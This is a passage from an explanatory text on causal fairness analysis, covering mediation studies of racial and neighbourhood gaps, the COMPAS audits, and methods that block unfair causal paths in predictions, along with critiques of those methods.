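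Among the American men, equal childhood status and equal test scores would separately close shares of the wage gap that add up to 92 percent, but making both equal would close only 74 percent. The separate figures overlap by 18 percent of the gap because childhood status affects wages partly through test scores, and both figures include that effect. This implies that about 70 percent of the contribution of childhood status passes through test scores. In the wealth-and-school example, equal wealth would close 69 percent of the gap, equal schools 48 percent and both together 83 percent, because both separate figures include the 2 points that run through wealth and then school.

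Fryer's omission of childhood status made little difference for wages. In these data, controlling for test scores but not childhood status closes 69 percent of the wage gap, compared with 66 percent in the corrected estimate. The choice between test scores and years of education matters much more. Black men had 0.7 fewer years of education on average, about a third of a standard deviation, so equalizing years of education would narrow the gap much less than equalizing test scores.

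An education reform that equalized years of education would leave a gap in log wages of −0.30, because the difference in childhood status would remain. Among men with the same childhood status, equal years of education would leave a gap of −0.26, which is easy to mistake for the gap after the reform.

The weakest assumption is that, among men of the same race and childhood status, nothing else affects both test scores and later outcomes. Parents' occupations could affect both, for example, but Jackson and VanderWeele had no data on them. Their main formulas also assume that a better childhood helps Black and white men equally. They treat test scores as a proxy for educational attainment, but scores also reflect a child's home, health and neighbourhood. A government can lengthen schooling or change teaching, but it can't directly raise scores. The 66 percent is therefore best read as the most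 that a very successful education policy might achieve, and the true figure could be well below it.

### School composition and mathematics

In *The Role of Opportunity to Learn and School Socioeconomic Composition*, Womack, Palardy and Park (2024) studied the scores of 4,597 American 15-year-olds who took an international mathematics test in 2012. They compared white boys with seven other groups defined by race and sex. In their diagram, group membership and a history of segregation affect the socioeconomic status of a student's school, which affects the student's *opportunity to learn*, meaning exposure to the mathematics on the test. The school's socioeconomic status and the student's opportunity to learn then both affect the score.

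The table gives each gap in standard deviations and the share of it that would disappear if the group had the same average as white boys on one of these mediators.

| Group | Gap from white boys | Equal school status | Equal opportunity to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black boys | −1.10 | 7% | 10% |
| Black girls | −1.00 | 15% | Not significant |
| Hispanic boys | −0.48 | 25% | 19% |
| Hispanic girls | −0.64 | 27% | Not significant |

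The article gives the reduction for Black boys from equal school status as 0.15 in one place and 0.12 in another. But the gap falls by only 0.08, from 1.10 to 1.02, which matches the 7 percent in the table.

Each reduction is the group's difference from white boys in the mediator, multiplied by the mediator's estimated effect in that group. Black boys and girls attended schools of similar status, about 0.57 and 0.52 standard deviations below those of white boys. But the estimated effect of school status was 0.12 for Black boys and 0.28 for Black girls, so the reductions are about 0.07 and 0.15. The estimated effects of opportunity to learn were similar, at 0.33 for Black boys and 0.38 for Black girls, but Black boys were 0.36 standard deviations behind white boys and Black girls only 0.11. Better access to mathematics would therefore produce a smaller reduction for Black girls, who already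 had almost as much access as white boys.

Womack and colleagues conclude that schools should target interventions at specific groups. The evidence for this is fairly weak for school status, because the confidence intervals for Black boys and girls overlap considerably. For opportunity to learn, the intervals for Black boys and girls barely overlap, but those for Hispanic boys and girls are almost the same.

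In a sensitivity analysis, they calculated how much of the remaining variation in the mediator and the test score a hidden factor would have to explain to make each result insignificant. For school status, the threshold ranges from 1 percent for Hispanic boys to 5.2 percent for Hispanic girls. The student's own socioeconomic status, the strongest factor they measured, explains 6.4 percent of the variation in scores, so a hidden factor of similar strength would make all four school status results insignificant. For opportunity to learn, a hidden factor would have to explain at least 9.5 percent, which they consider unlikely.

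Earlier achievement could easily explain a tenth of the variation in both variables, though, because of how the survey measured opportunity to learn. The measure was based mostly on how familiar students said they were with concepts such as vectors and cosines. A student who is good at mathematics will remember more of these than a classmate who had the same lessons. The survey tested each student only once, so the researchers had to use grade level and grade repetition as substitutes for earlier achievement.

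### Whether schools transmit the effects of neighbourhoods

*Are Neighborhood Effects Explained by Differences in School Quality?* (Wodtke, Yildirim and colleagues, 2020) tested the common assumption that children in poor neighbourhoods do badly because their schools are bad. It used a survey of American children who started kindergarten in 1998, with neighbourhood in place of the sensitive attribute and school quality as the mediator. The study measured a school's quality by how much faster its first-graders learned during the school year than during the previous summer, when only influences outside school affected their learning.

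A school's social and racial composition complicates the analysis because the neighbourhood affects it, and it may affect both teaching quality and children's scores. Family wealth has the same role in the running example. The researchers used *regression-with-residuals*, which replaces such a variable with the part that the attribute doesn't predict and then controls for that part.

In the running example, e1 is the part of wealth that group membership doesn't predict. Substituting W = −A + e1 into the equation for the exam score gives Y = −3A + 4S + 2e1 + e3. A regression on group, school quality and e1 therefore gives a group coefficient of −3, which is the correct total effect of group through paths that don't include school quality. The earlier regressions gave −2.3 or −1. Removing the group difference from a variable corrects the estimate here, but it would hide a disparity if a prediction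 model used the adjusted variable carelessly.

Living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood substantially lowered children's reading and mathematics scores, and the effect lasted until at least the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The researchers found no evidence that school quality transmitted any of this effect. School quality differed little between rich and poor neighbourhoods, and good schools helped children in both by similar amounts.

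In *Poor Neighborhoods, Bad Schools?*, Wodtke, White and Zhou (2026) used 168 measures of school quality, from class sizes and teaching methods to fights and staff morale, because a single measure might miss much of what makes a school good. Their data cover about 18,000 children who started kindergarten in 2010 at about 950 schools. By the end of third grade, children from neighbourhoods with a poverty rate of at least 20 percent scored about half a standard deviation lower than other children.

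Children from poor neighbourhoods attended schools where the share of pupils eligible for free lunches was one standard deviation higher. Differences in resources and teaching were mostly small, and these schools' measured contribution to learning was only about a tenth of a standard deviation lower.

The researchers first split the gap in scores using a flexible version of the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, in which school composition "explains" about four-fifths of the gap. They then estimated how much of the gap would disappear if children from poor neighbourhoods attended the kinds of schools that similar children from other neighbourhoods attend. Making all 168 measures equal in this way would close only 6 percent of the gap in reading and 5 percent in mathematics. The confidence interval for reading runs from a slight widening of the gap to a reduction of about 15 percent.

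These results differ so much because children at schools with few poor classmates mostly come from richer families. Without controls for family background, the estimated effect of school composition includes the effects of everything those families provide. The causal estimate controls for parents' income, education and occupation, the child's scores on entering kindergarten, and many other variables.

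The weakest assumption is again that no hidden factor affects both school choice and later scores. Here, however, the most likely bias would strengthen the conclusion, because if families with hidden advantages choose better schools, the estimate exaggerates those schools' effect on scores. The researchers calculate that even a hidden factor twice as influential as all their measures of family background would leave their conclusion largely intact.

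A more serious limitation is that the study estimates the effect of a narrow change, in which children from poor neighbourhoods receive the schools of *similar* children elsewhere, including children whose families are just as poor. A broader reform might therefore achieve more than 6 percent, just as it closes 2.8 points instead of 0.8 in the running example. It probably wouldn't achieve much more, because the school characteristics that differed most between neighbourhoods were only weakly associated with scores once the researchers controlled for everything else.

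Womack and colleagues found larger effects of school composition, perhaps because they studied older students and racial gaps. They also had no measure of earlier achievement, so some of the difference may reflect the students rather than their schools.

### The admissions advantage of the richest families

Some mediators, such as college admissions decisions, are easier to study because an institution creates them deliberately. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, linked admissions records from several American colleges to tax records and test scores. Children from the richest 1 percent of families were more than twice as likely to attend one of 12 elite private colleges as middle-class children with the same test scores. About two-thirds of this difference arose because the colleges admitted rich applicants at higher rates, and the rest because rich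 children were more likely to apply and to accept a place.

The researchers traced the higher admission rates to preferences for the children of alumni, the recruitment of athletes, and the weight that colleges gave to non-academic credentials. Students from affluent private schools tended to have stronger non-academic credentials. This raises the same question as the personal rating in the Harvard dispute, which is how much such ratings reflect the applicant and how much they reflect other people's judgement. A college would also struggle to defend these preferences as a way of finding the most promising students, because unlike test scores, they did not predict greater success after college.

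Because the comparison holds test scores fixed, it leaves out the ways money raises them. The study is therefore good evidence about how colleges treat rich applicants, but it greatly understates how much family income affects who attends.

### COMPAS and earnings

Plečko and Bareinboim also estimated direct, indirect and spurious effects for the COMPAS software, again treating age and gender as confounders, and criminal records and the current charge as mediators. The table shows how many percentage points each effect adds to the gap between non-white and white defendants, with 95-percent margins of error.

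| Effect | Actual reoffending | COMPAS prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 (± 2.6) | 6.0 (± 3.0) |
| Indirect | 5.1 (± 1.2) | 7.7 (± 1.5) |
| Spurious | 3.2 (± 1.5) | 3.8 (± 1.6) |
| Total | 8.2 | 17.5 |

The gap in predictions is about twice the gap in reoffending, and most of the excess comes from the direct effect of race. Race had no detectable direct effect on whether people reoffended, but it directly raised a non-white defendant's chance of a high-risk prediction by 6 percentage points. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that the software violates the legal ban on disparate treatment unless a court accepts the direct effect as a business necessity.

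That conclusion goes too far. COMPAS bases its scores on a long questionnaire and criminal records, and none of the questions is about race. The 6 points must therefore come from answers that the diagram leaves out, such as those about a defendant's family and friends. The 6 points may well be unfair, but they don't show that the software treats two people with identical answers differently.

The reoffending figures include only offences that the authorities discovered. If police watch non-white neighbourhoods more closely, the 8.2-point gap in those figures partly reflects a difference in detection, and a prediction that matched the gap exactly would reproduce the bias of the police.

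Rho and colleagues found neither a direct nor an indirect effect of race in data from the same county, because their diagram ruled both out. Plečko and Bareinboim's diagram allows race to affect both criminal records and predictions. Their diagram seems the safer choice, given how much evidence there is of biased policing.

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the same method to sex and earnings in the 2018 American Community Survey. The outcome was whether an employee earned more than the median of $42,000 a year. They treated age, race and nationality as confounders, and family status, education and work-related information as mediators. They found a large direct effect in favour of men, a smaller effect through the mediators and no significant spurious effect.

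This is reasonable evidence that education and recorded job characteristics don't explain the whole gap. It doesn't show how much employers discriminate, because the direct effect also includes anything the survey didn't measure, such as continuous experience in a job. The sample includes only employees, so it misses women who left work because of low pay or childcare. Because the outcome is a single cut-off, the analysis doesn't distinguish an employee earning $43,000 from one earning $200,000.

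### What happens when a score becomes a decision

An audit of a model's predictions can miss unfairness that arises when someone uses them to make decisions. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that has hired 49 percent of its female applicants and 51 percent of its male applicants. The company trains a model on these records, and the model correctly gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man a score of 0.51. If the company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all of the men and none of the women, which widens the gap in hiring rates from 2 percentage points to 100.

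They measure this change with the *margin complement*, which is the decision minus the score:

M = 1(S ≥ t) − S

Here S is the score, t is the threshold, and 1(S ≥ t) is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. In the example, M is 0.49 for men and −0.49 for women, so the gap in hiring is the 0.02 gap in scores plus the 0.98 gap in M.

The same split provably works for every path. Under the standard fairness model, if the score is the best possible prediction, each effect on the decision equals the effect on the real outcome plus the effect on M, the difference between the decision and the score. An auditor can then separate disparities that already existed from those that the threshold created.

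One audit of COMPAS found that applying a 50 percent threshold to the scores added noticeably to the direct, indirect and spurious effects. A small minority of defendants accounted for most of the direct effect. This makes sense because a threshold changes the decision only for people whose scores are close to it. An average effect of a few percentage points can therefore reflect a different decision for a few people and no change for everyone else.

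Another audit covered patients in the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. The model predicts which patients will die in hospital or stay in intensive care for more than ten days, and the hospital would monitor the half with the highest predicted risk most closely. The direct effect made Black patients less likely than white patients to receive this monitoring, while the indirect and spurious effects made them more likely to, and the cutoff made all three effects larger. Comparing overall rates would have hidden some of this, because the effects partly offset each other. The predicted outcome is a weak point because the length of a patient's stay depends partly on doctors' decisions. If doctors moved Black patients out of intensive care too early, the model would underestimate their need for it.

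Deciding that a path is acceptable does not settle whether a threshold may widen the gap. The paper therefore distinguishes *weak* business necessity, which lets a decision-maker pass on a disparity that already exists in the outcome but not enlarge it, from *strong* business necessity, which allows both. For example, a court may accept the use of prior offences without accepting a cut-off that magnifies their effect.

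### How far the direct share moves

In all these studies, the direct effect is whatever remains after the researchers account for the variables they chose. The table shows how much it depends on that choice.

| Gap | Variables accounted for | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Wages of Black and white men | Childhood status | 74% |
| | Childhood status and years of education | 63% |
| | Childhood status and test scores | 26% |
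| Incarceration of Black and white men | Childhood status | 55% |
| | Childhood status and years of education | 54% |
| | Childhood status and test scores | 19% |
| Reading scores in poor and other neighbourhoods | School composition, without family background | About 20% |
| | School composition, allowing for family background | 94% |

For wages, the direct share is 63 percent if the researchers measure education in years and 26 percent if they use test scores. People could therefore choose whichever figure helped them blame or defend employers for the gap. Test scores are probably the better measure of the skills employers pay for. But they also reflect more of what happened to the men in childhood, so the smaller figure is no better as a measure of how unfairly society treated them.

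Adding mediators doesn't always change the estimate. In the study of neighbourhoods, after the researchers had included school composition, adding 157 measures of resources, teaching, climate and effectiveness barely changed the reading estimate. A mediator can account for part of a gap only if it differs between the groups and also affects the outcome, and few of these measures did both. Controlling for family background changed the estimate far more than all of them together.

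An auditor who knows every input to a piece of software can make the direct effect disappear by treating them all as mediators. In the COMPAS data, the direct effect is 34 percent of the gap in predictions when the mediators are criminal records and the current charge. If the auditor added every answer on the questionnaire, the direct effect would fall to zero, because the software has no other information through which race could affect the score. The 6 points now counted as direct would become part of the indirect effect, and a court would have to decide for each question whether the answer is a fair basis for predicting crime.

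## Building predictions and decisions that block the unfair paths

Once a court or company has decided which paths are unfair, an engineer has to build a rule that blocks them. Suppose the university in the running example predicts applicants' exam scores from family wealth (W) and school quality (S), and only the direct path, the examiner's 1-point penalty, counts as unfair. The fair prediction is then 2W + 4S. It averages 4.8 points lower for group 1, which is the part of the gap that passes through wealth and school.

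### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

The simplest approach is to delete the group column and fit the regression again. The weight on wealth then rises from 2 to about 2.17 and the weight on school quality from 4 to about 4.05, so the gap in predictions is −5.01 instead of −4.8. The weights rise because the scores in the data still include the examiner's penalty, and children from poorer families and worse schools are more likely to belong to group 1. Wealth and school quality therefore act as partial proxies for group, and their weights include some of the penalty.

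In a linear model, the share of the direct effect that returns this way equals the share of the variation in group membership that the remaining columns predict, which is 21 percent here. If the university added first names and postcodes that together identified every child's group, the whole penalty would return.

The absorbed penalty also wrongly lowers predictions for children in group 0 whose records resemble those of group 1. Children in group 0 with W = −1.5 and S = 0.05 will score −2.8 on average, but the refitted model predicts −3.45. It makes the same prediction for children in group 1 with the same record, who will score −3.8 on average.

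A better method is to keep the column for A while fitting the model, then give everyone the same value of A when predicting. Setting A to 0 for everyone gives exactly 2W + 4S. The engineer therefore needs data on group membership to remove its influence, which is awkward for an organisation that avoids collecting such data.

The refitted regression also breaks Plečko and Bareinboim's rule that a permitted path should change the prediction by as much as it changes the real outcome, because −5.01 is larger in magnitude than −4.8. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* includes this rule in its definition of a fair predictor.

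*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) found the same behavior in neural networks, using simulated data. In a linear setting, networks trained to suppress only the direct effect of an attribute moved its weight onto the variables correlated with it. They also predicted more accurately than networks trained to prevent this shift, so an engineer who compares models by accuracy alone will tend to choose one that still uses the attribute through those variables.

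### Correcting one applicant

Giving everyone the same value of A in the last equation works only if the direct path is the only unfair one. If the paths through wealth are unfair too, an applicant's recorded wealth and schooling already contain part of the unfair effect. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) proposes correcting each applicant's record before making the prediction.

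Take an applicant from group 1 with W = −1.5 and S = 0.05. The full model predicts a score of 2 × (−1.5) + 4 × 0.05 − 1 = −3.8. The correction follows the same steps as the test for counterfactual fairness, except that A changes only along the unfair paths:

1. Recover her error terms from the equations. For wealth, e1 = −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, so her family is half a unit poorer than the average for her group. For school, e2 = 0.05 − 0.5 × (−1.5) + 0.2 = 1, so her school is a full unit better than her group and wealth would predict. She hasn't sat the exam yet, so e3 takes its average value of zero.
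2. Change A from 1 to 0 along those paths, and recalculate her wealth and school quality with the same error terms.
3. Predict her score from the corrected values.

| Unfair paths | Corrected wealth | Corrected school | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | 0.05 | −3.8 |
| Direct | −1.5 | 0.05 | −2.8 |
| Direct and all paths through wealth | −0.5 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| Every path | −0.5 | 0.75 | 2.0 |

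In the third row, her family's wealth rises by 1 unit, which raises her school quality by 0.5. The school equation still subtracts 0.2 for group 1, because the path through school alone is allowed. School quality is 0.5 × (−0.5) − 0.2 + 1 = 0.55, and the predicted score is 2 × (−0.5) + 4 × 0.55 = 1.2.

Her unusually good school counts in her favour in every row. Because the equations are linear, the correction adds the same number of points to the prediction for every applicant in group 1 (1, 5 or 5.8, depending on which paths are unfair). If wealth mattered more for some children than for others, the correction would differ from person to person.

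If any unfair path runs through a mediator, the engineer must know each applicant's group to correct for it. A US university that openly made this correction for race would probably break the law, given the Supreme Court's ruling against Harvard.

The method also depends heavily on getting the equations right. If an analyst estimated the effect of group on wealth as −0.6 instead of −1, he would calculate this applicant's e1 as −0.9 and attribute 0.4 units of her group's disadvantage to her own family. If he treated every path as unfair, he would then predict a score of 0.4 instead of 2.0. Even with the right equations, he has to assume that her error terms would have been the same in the other group, which he cannot confirm with any data.

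### Constraining the whole model

Nabi and Shpitser change the model of the population instead of the individual record. Statisticians often fit a model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Nabi and Shpitser do this under a constraint:

maximise L(D; α) subject to ε₁ ≤ g(D) ≤ ε₂

L is the likelihood of the data D under the parameters α, g is the estimated effect along the unfair paths, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the smallest and largest tolerable effects. The result is a "fair world" that resembles the real one as closely as the constraint allows. The same method can implement affirmative action if the lower limit requires a positive effect for a disadvantaged group along chosen paths.

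Nabi and Shpitser note that if only the direct path is unfair in a linear model, a limit of zero amounts to dropping A from the regression. In the running example, this gives weights of 2.17 and 4.05, so the constraint removes the direct effect, but wealth and school absorb part of it.

New applicants pose another problem because they come from the real world, where their wealth and schooling already carry the unfair effect. Nabi and Shpitser therefore ignore an applicant's own values for such mediators and average over the values that similar people would have in the fair world. "Similar" means alike in the characteristics that the constraint doesn't change, such as age. In the running example, group is the only such characteristic, so if the paths through wealth were unfair, all the children in a group would get the same prediction, however good or bad their schools.

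Nabi and Shpitser accept this loss because they think using the information as effectively as possible is what makes a prediction discriminatory. Chiappa and Gillam reply that only part of the information is unfair. The applicant above attends a much better school than her circumstances would predict, and averaging discards that difference along with her group's disadvantage. The individual correction seems clearly better here, provided the equations are good enough to separate the two.

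### The experiments of 2018

Nabi and Shpitser tested their method on two datasets. In the COMPAS records they predicted whether Black and white defendants would reoffend, and treated the path through prior convictions as fair. In Adult, a set of 48,842 census records, they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. There they treated both the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status as unfair.

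| Data | Unconstrained accuracy | Constrained accuracy | Accuracy with attribute dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 67.8% | 66.4% | 64.0% |
| Adult | 82% | 72% | 82% |

Without the constraint, the direct effect of race in COMPAS multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3, and the unfair effect of sex in Adult multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16. The constraint required both figures to lie between 0.95 and 1.05, where 1 means no effect. In COMPAS, it reduced accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, less than dropping race did. In Adult, dropping sex did not reduce accuracy, but the unfair effect remained because marital status was still in the model.

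The 10-point loss on the Adult data left the constrained model no more accurate than a dummy classifier, which ignores everything about the individual. Chiappa and Gillam, who used the same data and the same unfair paths, put the accuracy of such a classifier at about 74 percent.

For nonlinear data, Chiappa and Gillam replace the error terms with hidden variables that a neural network infers from each person's record. They draw many plausible values of these variables, recalculate the mediators with the attribute changed along the unfair paths, and average the predictions. If the model leaves out some influence of sex on marital status, the hidden variable can encode it, so the "corrected" record still depends on sex. To discourage this, they add a training penalty for differences between the hidden variables' distributions for men and women.

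On the Adult dataset, this method reached 80.2 percent accuracy after 8,000 training steps. By then, the penalty had removed about 99 percent of the measured difference between men and women in the hidden variable for marital status. Accuracy was 79.4 percent after 15,000 steps but fell to 74.0 percent after 20,000. The method kept far more information than averaging did, but the result depends on when the engineer stops training.

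They also altered the Berkeley admissions data to add discrimination against women. A model that used both sex and department predicted 71.6 percent of these decisions correctly, and one that used only the effect of department predicted 67.9 percent. The corrected model predicted 67.1 percent, so it removed the direct effect with little further loss of accuracy. In data on 1,000 German loan applicants, the correction had not reduced accuracy by the end of training, though the test set contained only 300 people.

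Engineers also need to check that the constraint has worked. In a simulation by Nabi and Shpitser, the direct effect was about 3, and the constraint required it to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. With a badly chosen outcome equation, the constrained model appeared to meet this requirement, but a more robust estimator showed that the effect was still 3.07.

### What each path costs in accuracy

Blocking a path usually makes predictions less accurate. In the running example, suppose the university corrects the prediction for every applicant in group 1, then adds one constant to everybody's prediction so that the overall average is right. If the correction removes a gap of d points, predictions are on average d/2 too high for one group and d/2 too low for the other, which raises the mean squared error by d²/4.

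Blocking only the direct path raises it by 0.25, and blocking every path raises it by 8.41. The increase from blocking a path depends on which others the engineer has already blocked. Blocking the direct path last, after removing the other 4.8 points, adds 2.65 instead of 0.25.

*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* deals with this by averaging the accuracy lost from blocking each path over every order in which an engineer could block them. This average is a *Shapley value*, a game-theory measure of each contributor's share of a joint total. In the running example, the loss is 1.45 for the direct path and 6.96 for the indirect paths together. Both come to 1.45 per point of gap removed, so neither removes more of the gap for the same loss of accuracy.

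On real data, the loss of accuracy depends on which path is blocked. Plečko and Bareinboim predicted salaries in the 2018 census data while blocking the effects of sex. Blocking the indirect effect reduced accuracy the most, and blocking the direct effect reduced the gap between men and women the most for each unit of accuracy lost. In the COMPAS data, they measured how well a model ranks people who reoffend above people who don't. Blocking the indirect effect of race lowered this measure by about 12 percent and narrowed the gap between the groups by 5 percentage points. Blocking the spurious effect lowered the measure by about 6 percent and narrowed the gap by 3 percentage points. Blocking the direct effect lowered the measure by almost nothing, since race had hardly any direct effect on reoffending in these data.

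The loss of accuracy depends partly on how the researchers block a path. They require the direct and indirect effects of the attribute on the prediction to each be zero, whereas the individual correction lets them offset each other. In their linear example with one mediator, this requirement leaves a predictor with zero weight on every variable. If wealth were the only mediator in the running example, the individual correction would predict 4(W + A), which breaks their rule because the 4 points it adds for group 1 count as a direct effect. A linear predictor that followed the rule would give every applicant the same score and raise the squared error by 24.4 instead of 8.4.

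Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict, but they measure accuracy against records that may themselves be unfair. The 0.25 in the running example is a loss of accuracy in predicting a biased examiner's marks, which shouldn't matter to a university that wants to know what applicants have learned. Edström and colleagues call such losses expected and even desirable. The loss of accuracy from blocking the path through schools is more serious, because a child with worse schooling may really know less mathematics.

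Such estimates could help show, at the last step of a disparate-impact case, whether the employer had an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

### Attributes such as age

Most of these methods compare two groups, but some attributes, such as age, are continuous. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of ages. Edström and colleagues instead use derivatives, which measure how fast a prediction changes as its inputs change. They require that a small change in age leave the prediction unchanged along an unfair path, and that the prediction respond at the same rate as the real outcome at every step along an allowed path.

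They prove that a predictor can meet both conditions only in certain cases. Suppose the direct path from attribute X to outcome Y is unfair and the arrow from mediator W to Y is allowed. A fair predictor then exists if and only if

∂²E[Y | X, W, other causes] / ∂W ∂X = 0

This means that X and W must not interact in their effect on the real outcome. If the prediction doesn't depend directly on X, its response to W can't depend on X either, and that response has to match the real outcome's.

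The running example passes this test because a unit of wealth adds 2 points in both groups. The earlier example of the suspicious admissions committee would fail an equivalent test for groups, because attending a selective school raises the chance of admission by 0.3 for group 0 and by 0.1 for group 1. A prediction that ignores group has to assign one value to attending a selective school, which cannot match both effects.

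When no fair predictor exists, the engineer has to compromise. Edström and colleagues first train an ordinary neural network, then retrain it with one penalty for effects along unfair paths and another for changes along allowed ones. In 500 simulated datasets without interaction, raising both penalties reduced the unfair effect and made the allowed effects more accurate. With interaction, the unfair effect shrank but the allowed effects did not become more accurate, so someone has to decide whether removing the unfair effect matters more than preserving the allowed ones.

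### Text from language models

Some systems produce several predictions at once. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, consider an analyst who asks a language model for fictional job applicants to test an employment service. She supplies a person's sex and age, and the model writes a story that includes education, employment and salary. Education is then both an output of the model and a mediator of the effect of sex on salary. The analyst may want to block the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep the effects that run through education.

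Their method doesn't alter the language model. It combines the model with a separate statistical model of the population:

1. A language model identifies the variables in the request.
2. The program estimates from survey data how these variables are distributed in the real population.
3. It takes a causal diagram from a library or asks a language model to propose one.
4. The analyst chooses which effects to remove, and the program adjusts the survey data accordingly. Each person keeps the same rank among people in similar circumstances, much as the applicant above kept her error terms.
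5. The program draws values from the adjusted data, and the language model writes a story around them.

Okanović and colleagues tested this with four language models, three American surveys and one synthetic population. When they removed all the effects, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between groups included zero in all 20 comparisons. When they allowed the paths through education, part of the salary gap remained, as intended.

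They also reversed the request, asking for a person's sex given their age, education and job. Ordinarily, a model could reproduce a stereotype by inferring that people in well-paid jobs are men. They prove that after full removal, the answer depends only on background variables such as age.

The evidence is good for the attributes that the program controls, but it doesn't extend to the rest of the story, where the paper warns that a model could still describe a female engineer in stereotyped terms. The method also needs a credible diagram and survey data that represent the right population. The paper acknowledges that experts may have to correct diagrams proposed by a language model.

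### The objection that everyone could do better

A more fundamental criticism is that a rule can block the unfair paths and still be a bad rule. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) examines a college that makes decisions under such constraints. Applicants' race affects their educational opportunities, which affect both their preparation for college and their test scores. The college sees only race and test score, and has a limited number of places.

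They imagine people with different views about whom the college should admit. Each of them values admitting an applicant with observed characteristics x by the formula

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to the underrepresented group, otherwise 0)

The number λ ≥ 0 measures how much the person values diversity. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if the college could adopt another policy that all of these people prefer. Under conditions discussed below, Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. Counterfactual fairness is the special case of path-specific fairness that treats every path as unfair.

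The proof begins with the fact that these people all rank the applicants within a group in the same order. If the college rejects one applicant and admits a less promising one from the same group, they would all prefer that it swap the two. An undominated policy must therefore use a single cut-off within each group.

With two groups, the college has two cut-offs to choose. Once it has chosen one, the number of places determines the other, so a single fairness equation is enough to determine both. But the definition requires fairness within each of several categories of applicant, so there are more equations than cut-offs. Cut-offs that satisfy the equation for one category will satisfy the equation for another only by coincidence, and would stop doing so if the number of applicants near a cut-off changed slightly. "Almost every" here means that the exceptions are a negligible part of all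 possible populations, as the exact centre is a negligible part of a dartboard.

### Why one version leads to a lottery

In the college example, the strictest version of the requirement leaves the college no choice of admissions policy. Applicants with a given race and test score must have the same chance of admission as they would have had if race had affected them differently along the unfair paths.

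Suppose every path is unfair, and the highest chance of admission the college gives anyone is 90 percent, for an applicant in group 0 with a score of 70. Had she belonged to group 1, she might have had any score. The policy is fair to applicants like her only if the average chance across those scores, weighted by how likely each one is, is also 90 percent. Since no chance is higher than 90 percent, the average can be that high only if every applicant in group 1 has a 90 percent chance.

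The same reasoning then applies to everyone else in group 0. Their chances must equal an average of group 1's chances, which are all 90 percent. All applicants therefore have the same chance, whatever their race or score. If there are places for half of them, that chance is 50 percent.

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulate 100,000 applicants, a third of them from the underrepresented group, for 50,000 places. A fairness rule meant to protect that group leads to a lottery, which would give it about 16,700 places. The college could instead give each group as many places as the lottery would but choose the best-prepared applicants within it, which would produce more graduates without reducing diversity. It could then move a few places to the underrepresented group and still have both more graduates and more diversity than under the lottery.

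### Where the theorems don't apply

The lottery result allows decisions to depend on anything that stays the same when the attribute changes along the unfair paths. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race didn't affect age, it could admit people by age alone, though that would be little better than a lottery. If only the direct path is unfair, the test score stays the same, so the college can go on admitting people by their scores. The college may have to resort to a lottery when the unfair paths run through the evidence it relies on.

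Both theorems also exclude cases in which a change of group would shift every applicant's record by the same amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that if race changed every test score by exactly c points, two cut-offs c points apart would be fair. The running example is such a case. If every path is considered unfair, the relevant comparison is with the other group, where each child in group 1 would have had 1 more unit of wealth, 0.7 more units of school quality and a predicted score 5.8 points higher. If the university adds 5.8 points to group 1's predictions and admits the highest scorers, every applicant gets the decision she would have received in the other group.

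This policy is also not dominated, because someone who valued a place for a group 1 applicant as much as 5.8 extra points on the exam would choose exactly the same cut-offs. If only the direct path were unfair, the corresponding value would be 1 point.

Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such constant shifts to be rare because race probably affects people's test scores in different ways, and that seems right. In the running example, we can calculate both of an applicant's error terms from her wealth and school quality, so we know her counterfactual record with certainty. But a single test score mixes opportunity, preparation and luck, so nobody could work out from it what she would have scored in another group.

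Even so, much of the lottery result comes from demanding exact equality. If a change of group would raise each prediction by 5.8 points plus a random amount that is usually tiny but could in principle take any size, the argument for a lottery applies again. Yet the policy of adding 5.8 points would still treat almost everyone as the definition requires, and the exceptions would be applicants close to the cut-off. A college that tolerated small departures could keep the policy. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against requiring exact equality for every possible record, but a much weaker one against reducing unfair effects to a low level.

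If the policy has to be fair only on average within broad categories of applicant, the lottery result no longer applies, though the policy will usually still be dominated. If it has to be fair only on average across the whole population, neither the lottery result nor the domination theorem applies. Even when a policy is dominated, it may be only slightly worse than the policy that dominates it.

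### People who value a fair process

The people in the theorem care only about which applicants the college admits, not how it decides. Someone who thinks that prejudice should never influence an admission, whatever the results, has a preference that the formula for u(x) can't express. If we added her to the group, she might prefer the fair policy, and then the other policy would no longer be one that everybody prefers. Many people accept this kind of reasoning when they want courts to exclude a confession obtained by torture, even if it would help to convict a guilty person.

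The theorem is therefore circular as an argument against her, because it leaves out her values from the start. Nilforoshan and colleagues say openly that they judge policies by their expected consequences and include any preference for diversity in the utility function.

Their result should still trouble her. She has to explain to applicants from the disadvantaged group why they should accept fewer places for the sake of a fair process. She is also unlikely to have had a lottery in mind, since it ignores everything that applicants have achieved. If her principle leads to a lottery when written as an equation, the equation probably expresses it poorly. And many people object to a path because of its consequences, such as keeping one group poor from one generation to the next, so they can't dismiss the theorem by appealing to process.

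People who judge policies by their consequences also have a choice to make, because they need a value for λ. In the running example, both sides would give group 1 a bonus and then admit the highest scorers. People who want to block unfair paths can use the causal model to calculate a bonus of 1, 5 or 5.8 points, depending on which paths they object to, while those who judge by consequences have to decide how many exam points a more diverse class is worth.
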